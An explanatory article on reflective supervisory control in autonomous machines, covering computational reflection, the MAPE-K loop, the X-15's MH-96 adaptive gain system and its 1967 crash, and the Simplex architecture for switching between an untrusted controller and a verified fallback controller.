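# Reflective supervisory control in autonomous systems: layers that monitor and change how a machine behaves

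## What a reflective supervisory layer is

A reflective supervisory layer is the part of an autonomous machine that monitors the machine's working software and changes that software while it runs. Engineers have designed, and in some cases built, such layers for aircraft, rail vehicles, mobile robots and cars. The reason is usually that designers cannot foresee every fault or spell of bad weather, and a moving machine often cannot wait for a person to adjust it.

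A self-driving car on a motorway might find the vehicles around it mainly by lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. When the car enters fog, water droplets scatter the laser light. The tracker, the program that turns echoes into a list of moving objects, now detects lorries at 60 metres, down from 150 a few minutes earlier. Nothing has broken, so the tracker still delivers its list, the planner still picks a path from it, and the car holds 108 km/h. But a second layer of software monitors the tracker rather than the road, recording the distance at which objects first appear. It detects the drop, lowers the planner's speed limit, and switches tracking to a program that uses radar, whose longer waves pass through fog with little loss.

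The tracker, the planner and the programs that steer and brake make up the functional layer, which does the task. The supervisor is a second layer that observes the functional layer and can intervene in it. To intervene as it did here, the supervisor needs a self-model, a record of the functional layer's parts, state and abilities. In this case, the self-model records that the lidar tracker depends on the lidar and currently works up to 60 metres, and that a radar tracker is available. The self-model is separate from the car's picture of the road, which might show a lorry 60 metres ahead but wouldn't record that the tracker misses lorries beyond that distance. A supervisor is reflective when it has a self-model and acts by changing the functional layer rather than only overriding that layer's output.

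### Computational reflection

The idea comes from research on programming languages. *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (Smith, 1982), a doctoral thesis at MIT, described 3-LISP, a version of the language LISP in which a running program can obtain a description of its own computation, change that description, and have the computation resume with the change in effect. Ordinary languages don't give a program this access. The interpreter, which carries out the program's instructions, works in the background, and the program can't find out things such as how long the current problem has taken.

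Smith's main requirement was that the self-description affect what the system does. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, including itself, without changing its behavior as a result. Smith gave the example of a canoeist who capsizes and later works out that he should lean downstream when leaving an eddy. The insight is worthless if he keeps paddling as before, and he could not have reached it if he had forgotten what he was doing just before he fell in. Reflection therefore needs information about the activity and must be able to change it.

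In *Computational reflection*, Pattie Maes defined a reflective system as one that "reasons about itself in a causally connected way", a definition that much later work starts from. She explained causal connection with a program that stores a robot arm's position as numbers. If someone pushes the arm, the numbers change, and if the program changes the numbers, the arm moves. A reflective system has the same two-way link with a representation of itself. In the fog example, the self-model might hold an entry reading "active tracker: lidar". If the lidar tracker crashes, the entry has to change. If the supervisor changes the entry to "radar", the car has to start tracking by radar; otherwise the entry is only a diagnostic display.

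Making such a link is the hard part. Maes's 1987 conference paper, *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, distinguishes two ways to do it. In procedural reflection, which 3-LISP uses, the description is the program that runs the system, so the two cannot disagree. In declarative reflection, the description is a separate set of statements about the running program, for example that it must finish within a certain time. Designers can then write the description to suit reasoning without also having to make it run fast, but something must keep it consistent with the program. Maes left open how far designers could achieve this in practice.

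The car's self-model is of the declarative kind, which matters for safety because its entries can be wrong. Maes's definition requires a reflective system to always have an accurate representation of the aspects of itself that it represents, but an entry such as "lidar range: 150 metres" can be false when the car is in fog. The entry is right as long as the measurements behind it are right. If those measurements come from the fogged lidar itself, one cause can make both the functional layer and its supervisor fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

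Even a well-kept self-model has limits, some of which Smith and Maes recognised from the start. Maes noted that a representation never contains everything about the thing it represents, and that some kernel of the system must stay beyond modification for the system to run at all. Smith observed that a system can reflect on itself only through some theory of itself, and that several theories will fit the same behaviour. If the car's self-model has only one number for lidar range, it cannot represent a lidar that still detects lorries at 100 metres but loses pedestrians in dark coats at 30. Reflection also lags behind behaviour, because in Smith's account a system can examine only what it was doing a moment earlier. If a car is travelling at 108 km/h and its self-model is half a second old, the model describes the car as it was 15 metres back.

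Reflective supervision also leads to a regress, because each supervisory layer could itself be supervised. Smith wanted the procedures that examine a computation to be open to examination themselves, to any depth. He defined 3-LISP as an endless tower of processors, each running the one below, and then showed that a finite machine can do the same work. A vehicle's stack must have a finite number of layers, so no layer supervises the top one.

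Maes reported in a footnote that by 1986 Smith was calling her kind of reflection "introspection" and kept "reflection" for systems that represent themselves in relation to the world around them. One example was a system that can represent whether its data accurately describe its domain. According to Maes, nobody had built such a system. The supervisor in the fog needs at least a modest version of this ability. A self-model that recorded only whether each program was running would show nothing wrong, because every program is running even though the tracker's output doesn't match the road.

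Researchers extended reflection from programming languages to whole systems by applying it to software architecture, meaning the large parts of a system and the connections between them. *Architectural Reflection* (Tisato, Savigni and Cazzola, 2000) uses that term for the computation a system performs about its own architecture. *Reflecting on Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Andersson, de Lemos and colleagues, 2009) sets out a general reference model in which a base level does the system's work and a meta-level holds a model of the base level. The meta-level can inspect this model (introspection) or modify it (intercession), and modifications also change the running system. The architectural model typically represents components and connectors, whereas a reflective language works with objects and method calls. The paper uses an autonomous vehicle to show two causal links operating at once.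 One connects the road to the vehicle's representation of the road. The other connects the vehicle's software to the model of that software, so adding a component to the model adds it to the vehicle.

A fine-grained model allows more kinds of change than a coarser one, but it is larger and more complex, and every move from base level to meta-level takes computing time. Andersson and colleagues held that all self-adaptive software is reflective, often under some other name. That is close to true by definition, since they took self-adaptation to mean software changing its behaviour by reflecting on itself. When judging safety, it helps to count a system as reflective only if it has an actual self-model, because errors in that model are a separate way for the machine to fail.

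### The MAPE-K loop

Reflection links the model to the machine but does not provide a procedure for using that link. The usual procedure comes from the management of computer centres. In 2001 IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the company's answer. Autonomic computing systems, named after the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature, manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. Each managed element, such as a database or a printer, has an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step, hence the name MAPE-K. In vehicle terminology, the managed element is the functional layer and the manager is the supervisor.

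Lecture slides from IBM (2004) trace a single error through the loop. A server reports that it cannot find a file it depends on. The monitoring step combines such reports into a symptom. The analysis step uses a decision tree to find a treatable cause and picks a remedy. The planning step turns the remedy into actions (check the file path, then set it correctly), and the last step carries them out. In another lecture from IBM (2004), monitoring passes a symptom to analysis, analysis passes a type of change to planning, and planning passes a plan to the last step. The fog example follows the same steps, with invented but plausible numbers.

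Monitoring starts with raw measurements, such as how many echoes come back per sweep, how many of them come from the first few metres, how far away each tracked object was when it first appeared, and how much lidar and radar disagree. Andersson and colleagues separated the probes that take measurements from the gauges that look for patterns in them. Gauges are needed because one odd sweep should not trigger the rest of the loop. Monitoring then reports a symptom, such as a drop in the distance of first detection from 150 metres to 60 over the last twenty seconds.

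Analysis has to find the cause of the symptom, which could be fog, dirt on the sensor's window, a failing laser, or a road with nothing on it beyond 60 metres. Dirt needs washing off, while a dead laser needs a replacement that lasts the whole trip. If the road is empty, no change is needed, and slowing down would be a false intervention, meaning an intervention when the functional layer was behaving safely. Here the evidence can separate the cases. Faint close echoes in every direction suggest fog, echoes from one patch suggest dirt, and if the radar detects a van at 140 metres, the road is not empty. The result is a type of change, in this case driving more slowly and relying less on the lidar.

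Planning turns that into numbers and an order of events. A car at speed *v* that reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at a rate *a* needs

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

metres to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car doing 108 km/h (30 metres per second) needs 15 + 112.5 = 127.5 metres, over twice what the lidar tracker now covers. Setting *d* to 60 and solving for *v* gives 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The plan puts the speed limit first and the change of tracker second, since the lower speed helps at once and the change of tracker might go wrong.

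Execution then writes the new limit into the planner, starts the radar tracker alongside the lidar one, waits for its list of objects to settle, connects it to the planner and records the change in the self-model. The next pass through the loop checks whether the changes worked. If the radar tracker proves reliable to 120 metres, the supervisor can raise the limit again. In patchy fog, the supervisor could switch between trackers every few seconds, so a sensible rule in the knowledge store requires a minute of clear air before switching back to the lidar tracker.

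Kephart and Chess had already described this order, with safety first and full diagnosis later. They imagined an accounting system that installs five new modules and, minutes later, finds faulty output in three of them. It immediately goes back to the old version and only then works out which module caused the fault. A car has less time, because at 72 km/h it travels 20 metres during every second of analysis, whereas accountants can correct a wrong invoice the next week. The car's old configuration may also be the one that the fog has made unsafe.

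Loops can also be stacked. In IBM's scheme, higher managers translate business policy into goals and pass them to the managers that operate the equipment. Tomforde, Hähner and colleagues, in *Know thyself*, proposed three such loops for technical systems in general. A reaction layer does the ordinary work, under real-time limits where the task imposes them. An adaptation layer adjusts the reaction layer to new situations, and a reflection layer assesses whether changing the lower two is worth the risk. The reflective operator of the RailCab rail vehicle and metacontrol both belong to this family. Sanz, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Improved Resilience Controllers Using Cognitive Patterns*, use the term "metacontrol" for a controller that controls another controller.

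### The ladder of intervention

Supervisors differ most in how deeply they can intervene in the functional layer, and the possible interventions can be ranked by depth.

| Intervention | What it changes | In the fog |
|---|---|---|
| Veto or override an output | A single command; the functional layer stays as it was | The supervisor brakes although the planner called for steady speed |
| Retune a parameter | A number inside the functional layer | The planner's speed limit drops from 108 to 72 km/h |
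| Switch the controller | Which of several ready-made controllers is in charge | A cautious controller that only keeps its lane takes over from one that overtakes |
| Replace components | The parts of the functional layer and their connections | The radar tracker takes the place of the lidar tracker |
| Change the goal | The task itself | The car abandons its destination and looks for a safe place to stop |

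Reflection proper begins with retuning, because that is where the supervisor first changes the functional layer itself. Many safety monitors only compare each command with a limit and block or replace those that violate it. This leaves the planner unchanged, so it may well issue the same bad command a tenth of a second later, and the monitor has to catch it every time. But such a monitor doesn't need a self-model. It can be a few lines of code that engineers test separately, and it cannot make the planner worse.

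A supervisor needs a self-model to be reflective, however high it reaches on the ladder. A table that lowers the steering response as speed rises retunes a parameter, but it contains no model of the controller whose parameter it sets. Some researchers set a stricter standard. Tomforde and colleagues listed changes to parameters, algorithms, structure and goals, which match the upper part of the ladder fairly well, but they reserved "self-reflection" for systems that can also define their own goals and improve in situations their designers may not have anticipated. They warned that reflection can worsen performance in particular cases, and expected improvement on average over the long run. Average improvement is a weak assurance for a vehicle, where one bad reconfiguration (a change to the functional layer's parameters, active controller, components or goals while it runs) can kill someone.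 Tomforde and colleagues allowed for such cases by asking that hard limits take precedence wherever a loss of performance is unacceptable.

In automated driving, the operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, for which a vehicle's makers designed it to drive. If dense fog lies outside that domain, switching trackers doesn't make it right to carry on, so the supervisor has to change the goal and end the trip.

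The minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. On a motorway, the hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than the car's current lane, so the car may have to drive several hundred more metres with the same poor sensors.

### Fixed, adaptive, learned and human supervisors

The ladder describes what a supervisor can do to the layer below, but not where the supervisor's own decisions come from or whether they can change.

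A fixed supervisor uses rules and parameters that its designers set beforehand and that do not change during operation. An example of a fixed rule is "If first-detection range stays under 80 metres for two seconds, change to radar". The supervisor can still change the system substantially by repeatedly retuning or rebuilding the functional layer. When a fixed supervisor is wrong, someone wrote the wrong rule or left one out, and an engineer can in principle find the mistake by reading the rules.

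An adaptive supervisor's rules or parameters change during operation. For example, it might treat a lidar's average range over the past month as normal and react to any sharp fall below it. This accounts for differences between individual sensors, but if the lidar decays slowly enough, the average falls with it and the supervisor never raises an alarm. This can happen even when every line of the program is correct, because the failure depends on the sensor's past readings. Testers would have to reproduce that history to find the fault.

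A learned supervisor makes its decisions with a trained model, such as a neural network that has processed thousands of hours of recorded lidar sweeps and outputs a probability that the tracker is missing something. The supervisor is also adaptive if it keeps learning on the road, but a network frozen before sale still counts as learned. Such a network may pick up signs of trouble that no engineer would have thought to write down. It may also fail on some combination of drizzle and low sun, and nobody could trace the failure to a faulty rule because the network has no written rules. Maes had already argued in *Computational reflection* that learning would not free a system from incomplete and error-prone knowledge, since no system could learn its domain perfectly. She recommended that the system reason explicitly about its own limits. To do this, a learned supervisor must detect when a situation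 lies outside its training, and that judgement may itself rest on a trained model.

All three are machinery, unlike a human supervisor such as a safety driver behind the wheel or an operator watching from a control room. A person can recognise a situation that no designer listed and can decide that the goal itself was a mistake, but takes seconds to grasp what is going on and pays less attention the longer nothing happens. Kephart and Chess expected the human part to shrink by stages. Automated functions would at first only gather information for administrators, later suggest actions, and then take over the lower-level decisions, leaving people with fewer and more general ones. They also thought that the manager and the managed element might eventually merge. That could be a harmless simplification in a computer centre, but in a vehicle it would remove the separation that lets a supervisor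 keep working when the functional layer has gone wrong.

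## The X-15's self-adjusting flight control and the crash of 1967

The X-15 rocket plane had a supervisory layer long before the term "reflective layer" existed. Three X-15s made 199 research flights for NASA and the US Air Force between 1959 and 1968. On each flight, a B-52 bomber carried the aircraft to about 45,000 feet (14 km) and released it. The pilot then lit the rocket, climbed, coasted and glided to a landing in California, on average about 12 minutes later. The third aircraft carried the MH-96, a Honeywell flight control system that monitored its own control loop and adjusted it in flight.

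Engineers installed the MH-96 in 1961, two decades before Smith's thesis on reflection and four decades before IBM's MAPE-K loop. They called it "self-adaptive". NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives the definition they used, a system that changes its parameters through "an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment". That process covers most of the MAPE-K loop. In the later terminology, the MH-96 was a fixed supervisor because its rule never changed, and it intervened by adjusting a parameter. It had a built-in assumption about what a small vibration meant, but no explicit self-model.

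### Gain and the limit cycle

An X-15 pilot used the stick to command a rate of rotation, for example nose up at 5 degrees per second. The MH-96 control system calculated the error, which was the difference between the rate the designers wanted at each moment and the rate gyroscopes measured. It multiplied this error by a number called the gain to determine how far to move the tail surfaces. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 4 degrees per second would move them by 2 degrees.

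What those 2 degrees achieve depends on the air. If one degree of tail movement produces a turning acceleration *M*, and the gain is *K*, then an error *e* produces an acceleration of

*K* × *M* × *e*.

*M* is large in fast flight through dense air and almost zero at the edge of space. For the aircraft to respond the same way everywhere, *K* has to rise as *M* falls.

*K* has an upper limit because the tail takes time to move. By the time a correction takes effect, the error may have reversed, in which case the correction makes it worse. The resulting swings die out if *K* is below a critical gain, but above it they grow until some part of the machine reaches its maximum travel or speed. The oscillation then continues at a constant size and is called a limit cycle.

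The MH-96 used the first signs of this oscillation as a measurement. Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the mechanism. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the loop would begin to oscillate, and a second circuit turned them into a voltage proportional to their size. The system compared that voltage with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the comparison as

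*y* = |filtered control signal| − *k*,

where *k* is the threshold for acceptable oscillation. When *y* was negative, small motors raised the gain, and when it was positive they lowered it. The gain was therefore meant to stay at the very edge of stability. When the aircraft descended and the tail became more effective, the oscillation would grow and the gain would come down.

The MH-96's self-adjusting gain suited the X-15 because it required no measurement of the air. A more conventional design looks up the gain in a table according to speed and air pressure, so it needs working air sensors and good advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The X-15's pressure-based airspeed and altitude displays worked only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet, and the aircraft reached 354,200 feet (108 km). At such heights the tail was useless, so small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft.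 The MH-96 also used its gain to control these rockets, since a high gain normally meant thin air. It armed them when the average gain rose to 90 per cent and disarmed them when it fell to 60 per cent.

### Sixty-five flights

The adaptive system was reliable, with only two lasting failures affecting its performance in 65 flights. According to NASA, pilots rated it clearly better than the fixed-gain systems of the other two X-15s in thin air, especially during re-entry, when its higher gain damped out the aircraft's swaying before the forces built up. In denser air the ratings were about the same. The system also coped with a half-inch experimental coating on one side of the tail, and on the simulator it kept the aircraft flyable with aerodynamics that no pilot could have handled unaided. Thompson and Welsh pointed out that the fixed-gain aircraft had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6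 and questioned whether operational aircraft needed an adaptive system at all.

The gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some vibration at the filter's frequency, so they drove the gain too low. Slack in the mechanical linkage hid small oscillations, which let the gain drift too high. Pilots seldom noticed either error, but on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. One of these incidents began with a modest stick movement while the pitch gain was at its maximum.

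### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was to fly the third X-15 to 250,000 feet (76 km) and run several experiments on the way. A pod on the right wingtip held a motor-driven probe that had never operated on a high-altitude flight, and the programme's managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams soon reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and its instruments. The timings are from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, which draws on the accident board's report.

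The noise also reached the MH-96. Its filter could not distinguish electrical noise from the oscillation caused by excessive gain, so the system kept lowering the gain when it was not too high. These false interventions would hardly have mattered in the lower atmosphere, since the X-15 handled acceptably even at minimum gain. Near space, however, the low gain also disarmed the reaction controls just as the tail was losing its effect in the thinning air, and no cockpit light showed that they were off. The reaction-control rockets stayed off for almost the whole coasting phase. According to Thompson and Welsh, they happened to rearm just before each scheduled manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when Adams tried it.

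During a planned rocking of the wings, the aircraft banked further than intended and its nose began to drift right. Dydek and colleagues put the peak altitude at 266,000 feet (81 km), with the nose 15 degrees off course. Adams switched to a second hand controller that operated the rockets directly, apparently misread his display, and turned the nose further off course. At 240,000 feet the aircraft was at right angles to its flight path and entered a spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put the loss of control slightly lower, at 230,000 feet, and the speed near Mach 5.

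The spin stopped half a minute later. Adams had held the controls against it for most of that time, and the aircraft's natural stability helped. The X-15 was now at about 120,000 feet (37 km), upside down in a 45-degree dive at Mach 4.7. Seven seconds later the tail surfaces began swinging up and down through 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second, the fastest their actuators could move them, and they kept swinging for 17 seconds. The aircraft broke up between 60,000 and 65,000 feet, under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

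### Why the gain did not come down

The gain had climbed to its maximum during the spin. It should have dropped steeply as the aircraft fell into thicker air, but saturation prevented this. An electronic signal cannot exceed the limits of its circuit. A large, slow command, such as a pilot's full stick against a spin, holds the signal at its limit, so the small, fast oscillation that should appear on top of it disappears. The filter then passes almost no signal, so *y* is negative and the motors keep the gain where it is or raise it further.

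Once the gain is above critical, the oscillation grows until the actuators reach their top speed, and then it sustains itself. The X-15 was especially vulnerable because the same two tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. The pitch oscillation took up the actuators' full speed, so Adams lost effective control of pitch and roll. Thompson and Welsh left open whether the commands that blocked the gain reduction came from Adams or from the system.

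Within a few minutes, the MH-96 had registered noise as oscillation in the climb and missed a real oscillation that was tearing the aircraft apart in the dive. Both errors occurred because it relied on one signal, the filter's output, to assess the condition of the loop. A low output could mean either that the loop was stable or that the circuit was saturated, and the MH-96 could not distinguish between them. The two electronic channels on each axis protected against a broken component but not against this problem, because a command large enough to saturate one channel would also saturate the other.

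A second monitor on the same flight had a similar weakness. About ten seconds into the spin, a circuit for detecting failed gyroscopes switched off the yaw damping. The circuit treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees per second as a gyroscope fault, but the gyroscope was working and the aircraft was turning that fast.

One remedy is to stop raising the gain whenever a signal or actuator is at its limit, because the oscillation measurement is then uninformative. Another is to check the gain against an independent measurement, such as altitude. Air is roughly 16 times as dense at 60,000 feet as at 120,000, so even a crude altitude reading would have shown that maximum gain was wrong, although the X-15's inertial altitude was suspect that day. Later designs that tune controllers by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have the same problem, because their reward is also a measurement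 that can saturate.

### The pilot, the displays and the ground

The MH-96 was mostly responsible for the break-up, since Barshi and colleagues attribute the destructive loads to the tail oscillation. It contributed indirectly to the heading error. Working reaction controls would have resisted the drift, but Adams also had a confusing display. His main attitude instrument was in a rarely used precision mode, and his control movements suggest he read it as if it were in its normal mode.

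The accident board also suspected vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* treats vertigo as the only explanation for the pilot's failure to notice the drift, and reports that the board wanted future X-15 pilots screened for it. Barshi and colleagues regard this as speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the powered climb or the experimental manoeuvres, and put more weight on his workload and on controls that worked only intermittently. NASA (2015) says only that the electrical trouble made his inertial instruments unreliable and may have disoriented him. This seems the safest reading, because bad instruments and vertigo could lead a pilot to make much the same movements.

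Controllers on the ground also had evidence of trouble. Their telemetry became erratic when the arcing started, and one of them noticed that its altitude and speed readings disagreed with the radar. The flight controller still kept reassuring Adams, and ten seconds after the peak told him, "Your heading is going in the right direction". The board later recommended a heading indicator for the control room. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The accident involved a common-cause failure, in which a single electrical fault degraded the instruments, the supervisor and the telemetry.

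Adams could have lowered the gain by hand, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that it was the problem. He was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the second controller. Barshi and colleagues believe he forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. Thompson and Welsh put only part of the blame on the adaptive concept. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would also have prevented this failure, but adaptation was supposed to work despite such compromises in the aircraft's design.

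### The re-analysis of 2010

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined what a modern adaptive controller would have done in the accident. Their 2008 conference paper describes an earlier version of the work. They built a computer model of the X-15's motion from flight measurements, wind-tunnel data and theory, and added a reconstruction of the MH-96. A simple automatic controller took the pilot's place and flew a typical high-altitude mission. With no faults, the simulated aircraft generally kept its altitude error below 1 per cent of the maximum height.

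Eighty seconds into the simulated flight, the researchers cut the effectiveness of the right tail surface by 80 per cent to represent the electrical disturbance. The aircraft's heading drifted and hovered around 15 degrees near the peak of the flight, and then the aircraft fell into a spinning dive with a limit cycle in the adaptive gain. Unlike in the real flight, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and the aircraft never recovered from the spin, probably because the model included none of Adams's recovery technique.

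The replacement controller starts from a conventional design with gains worked out at ten points along the planned trajectory. An adaptive part then adjusts further parameters according to how far the aircraft departs from a reference model, a calculation of how a healthy aircraft would behave. If *e* is that departure, the controller first works out *e*<sub>Δ</sub>, the portion that arises only because an actuator has reached its limit, and adapts to

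*e*<sub>u</sub> = *e* − *e*<sub>Δ</sub>.

Suppose the new controller calls for 10 degrees of tail movement and the tail can deliver only 6. The missing 4 degrees will push the aircraft off course, but they are no reason to change the controller's parameters, so the controller subtracts their effect. The MH-96 did not do this. The new design also has a mathematical proof that the errors stay bounded under its assumptions. In the simulation with the damaged tail, the new controller remained stable and completed the mission almost as accurately as with an intact tail, even though its actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

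Dydek and colleagues concluded that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. One simulated failure cannot support that conclusion. The simulation shows that an 80 per cent loss on one control surface can produce something like the accident, but the NASA accounts describe a different chain of events, in which noise lowered the gain and disarmed the rockets. The 2008 paper treated flight recordings of the crash as unavailable and relied on a history based on radio transcripts, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of altitude, attitude and gain from the flight in 1970. Its model limited how far the tail could move to 30 degrees either way, but the limit that mattered in the final dive was how fast the tail could move. The simulation also had no human pilot who could misread a display. The stability proof relies on a linear approximation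 around the planned trajectory, and an inverted dive at Mach 4.7 is far from that trajectory.

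## The Simplex architecture: switching to a controller that can be trusted

The MH-96 adjusted the same controller that was flying the X-15, so it had to use that controller's signals to determine whether the controller was working properly. The Simplex architecture pairs a complicated controller, which nobody can prove safe, with a simple one that engineers have verified. It avoids having to assess the complicated controller by checking only whether the simple one could still rescue the machine. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about an aviation standard, traces the name "Simplex" to work published in 1998. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle behind the architecture in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

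Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program works, but cannot prove the same of a fast one. The system runs the fast program first, under a timer, and lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. The system then makes a quick pass through the output to check that it is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does.

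A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Sha argued that a machine can safely carry out a doubtful command as long as the simple controller can handle the resulting state.

A Simplex system has an untrusted high-performance controller, a trusted fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module is a fixed supervisor whose small self-model describes what the fallback controller can do. The self-model contains nothing about the untrusted controller, which could be a neural network or a buggy program. Sha gives the practical example of the Boeing 777. Boeing developed a sophisticated normal controller for it and added a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Under its normal controller, the 777 should stay within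 the range of flight that the secondary controller can keep stable.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. The decision module checks the system at regular intervals and lets the untrusted controller act for one more period only if the state will still be recoverable afterwards.

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it in one. When the untrusted controller's command passes the check, the next state is also recoverable. When the command fails, the fallback controller takes over from the current state, which is recoverable because the previous check passed. This holds for any untrusted controller, because the argument doesn't depend on how that controller works.

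For many machines, engineers describe the recoverable region with a Lyapunov function, a single number that measures how far the machine is from where it should be and that always falls while the fallback controller is in charge. Let *x* be a list of the machine's departures from its target state, such as the tilt of a pole and the speed at which it is tipping. A common choice is

*V*(*x*) = *x*′*Px*,

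where *P* is a table of fixed weights and *x*′ is the same list written as a row. If the machine under fallback control follows the linear equation d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, then *V* changes at the rate *x*′(*A*′*P* + *PA*)*x*. Engineers pick a matrix *Q* for which *x*′*Qx* is positive everywhere except at the target, and solve *A*′*P* + *PA* = −*Q* for *P*. The rate of change is then −*x*′*Qx*, so *V* falls until the machine reaches its target.

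The states with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The fallback controller never lets the state out of this ellipse, because leaving would require *V* to rise. Engineers make *c* as large as they can without including an unsafe state or one where the equations stop being accurate. If *f*(*x*, *u*) is the predicted state after one period of command *u*, the switching rule becomes: allow *u* only if

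*V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) ≤ *c*.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions. The estimate of the current state must be correct, and the model that predicts the next state (the plant model) must match the real machine. The fallback controller must be available whenever the decision module switches to it. The check must run often enough that the state cannot leave the region between checks. Sha similarly called for engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller runs on time.

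### A braking example

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The untrusted controller might, at worst, accelerate at 3 metres per second squared.

With speed *v* and fallback braking *b*, the car needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop, which here is 400/12 = 33.3 metres. The current state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away. But the decision module looks only once every *T* seconds, and until it looks again the car may be accelerating at the worst rate *a*. In that time the car covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 metres and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. The untrusted controller may therefore continue only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

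*D* = *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

With a check every 0.1 seconds, the car could travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check, then need 34.3 metres to stop, so the switch must come at about 36.4 metres. With a check every 0.5 seconds, it could travel 10.4 metres, reach 21.5 m/s and then need 38.5 metres to stop, so the switch must come at about 48.9 metres. Two thirds of the extra 12.5 metres is distance covered before the next check, and the rest is the longer stopping distance at the higher speed.

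This rule assumes the worst command in every period. A decision module that receives the actual command can simulate it instead and switch later. If the untrusted controller is holding a steady speed, the module can delay the switch until 35.3 metres, and if the controller is already braking at 3 metres per second squared, until 34.3 metres.

The car in the example can still crash if the assumptions are wrong, even when the decision module follows its rule exactly. If the distance sensor reads 3 metres too long, the fallback controller starts braking 3 metres late and the car hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², it hits at about 14 m/s (52 km/h). Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so a Simplex design made for the intact machine may no longer work. They proposed a modified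 architecture for software and physical failures that occur together. On an X-15 with a weakened tail surface, for example, a fallback controller designed for a healthy tail could have relied on more force than the tail could produce.

Designers can protect against a wet road by assuming weaker brakes. With a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in the formula, the switch comes at 53.5 metres, which is 17 metres too early on a dry road. Cautious assumptions like this shrink the recoverable region, which causes more false interventions and gives the owner less use of the better controller.

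### Switching back

Early Simplex designs left the untrusted controller disabled after a failure until someone re-enabled it by hand. That works in a laboratory, but a delivery robot won't finish its round if it loses its main controller at the first bend. If the decision module instead returns control as soon as the rule allows, the system may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth between controllers.

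The braking car would switch back and forth in this way. Suppose a check finds it 36.3 metres from the obstacle, just inside the limit, so the fallback controller brakes. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 19.4 m/s, 34.33 metres from the obstacle. The rule requires only 34.30 metres at that speed, so the untrusted controller takes over and accelerates, and the car fails the next check. The car stays safe, but it brakes hard and accelerates several times a second.

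The standard remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for switching away and the threshold for switching back. A controller might lose control when *V* reaches 1 and regain it only when *V* has fallen to 0.1. Designers can also require a minimum dwell time between switches. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses two other rules. Under the first, the system simulates the untrusted controller several periods ahead and returns control only if that controller would pass every check. The second requires extra room. The paper's small rover, at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, is recoverable with 0.41 metres clear around it, but the untrusted controller regains control only with 0.81 metres clear. Phan and colleagues pointed out that a poor rule for switching back reduces performance but not safety, because the ordinary check still applies to every later command.

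### Filtering and blending commands

A full switch is a blunt response to a command that is only slightly too bold. Safety filters leave the untrusted controller in charge and change each unsafe command as little as possible. Many of them use a control barrier function, a quantity *h*(*x*) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the controller proposes *u*₀, the filter finds the command *u* that minimises

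|*u* − *u*₀|² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The constant *α* sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. In the braking example, *h* could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, and the filter would require *h* to still be positive after the next period. If the untrusted controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 36 metres away, this filter cuts the acceleration to just under 2, whereas Simplex would brake at 6.

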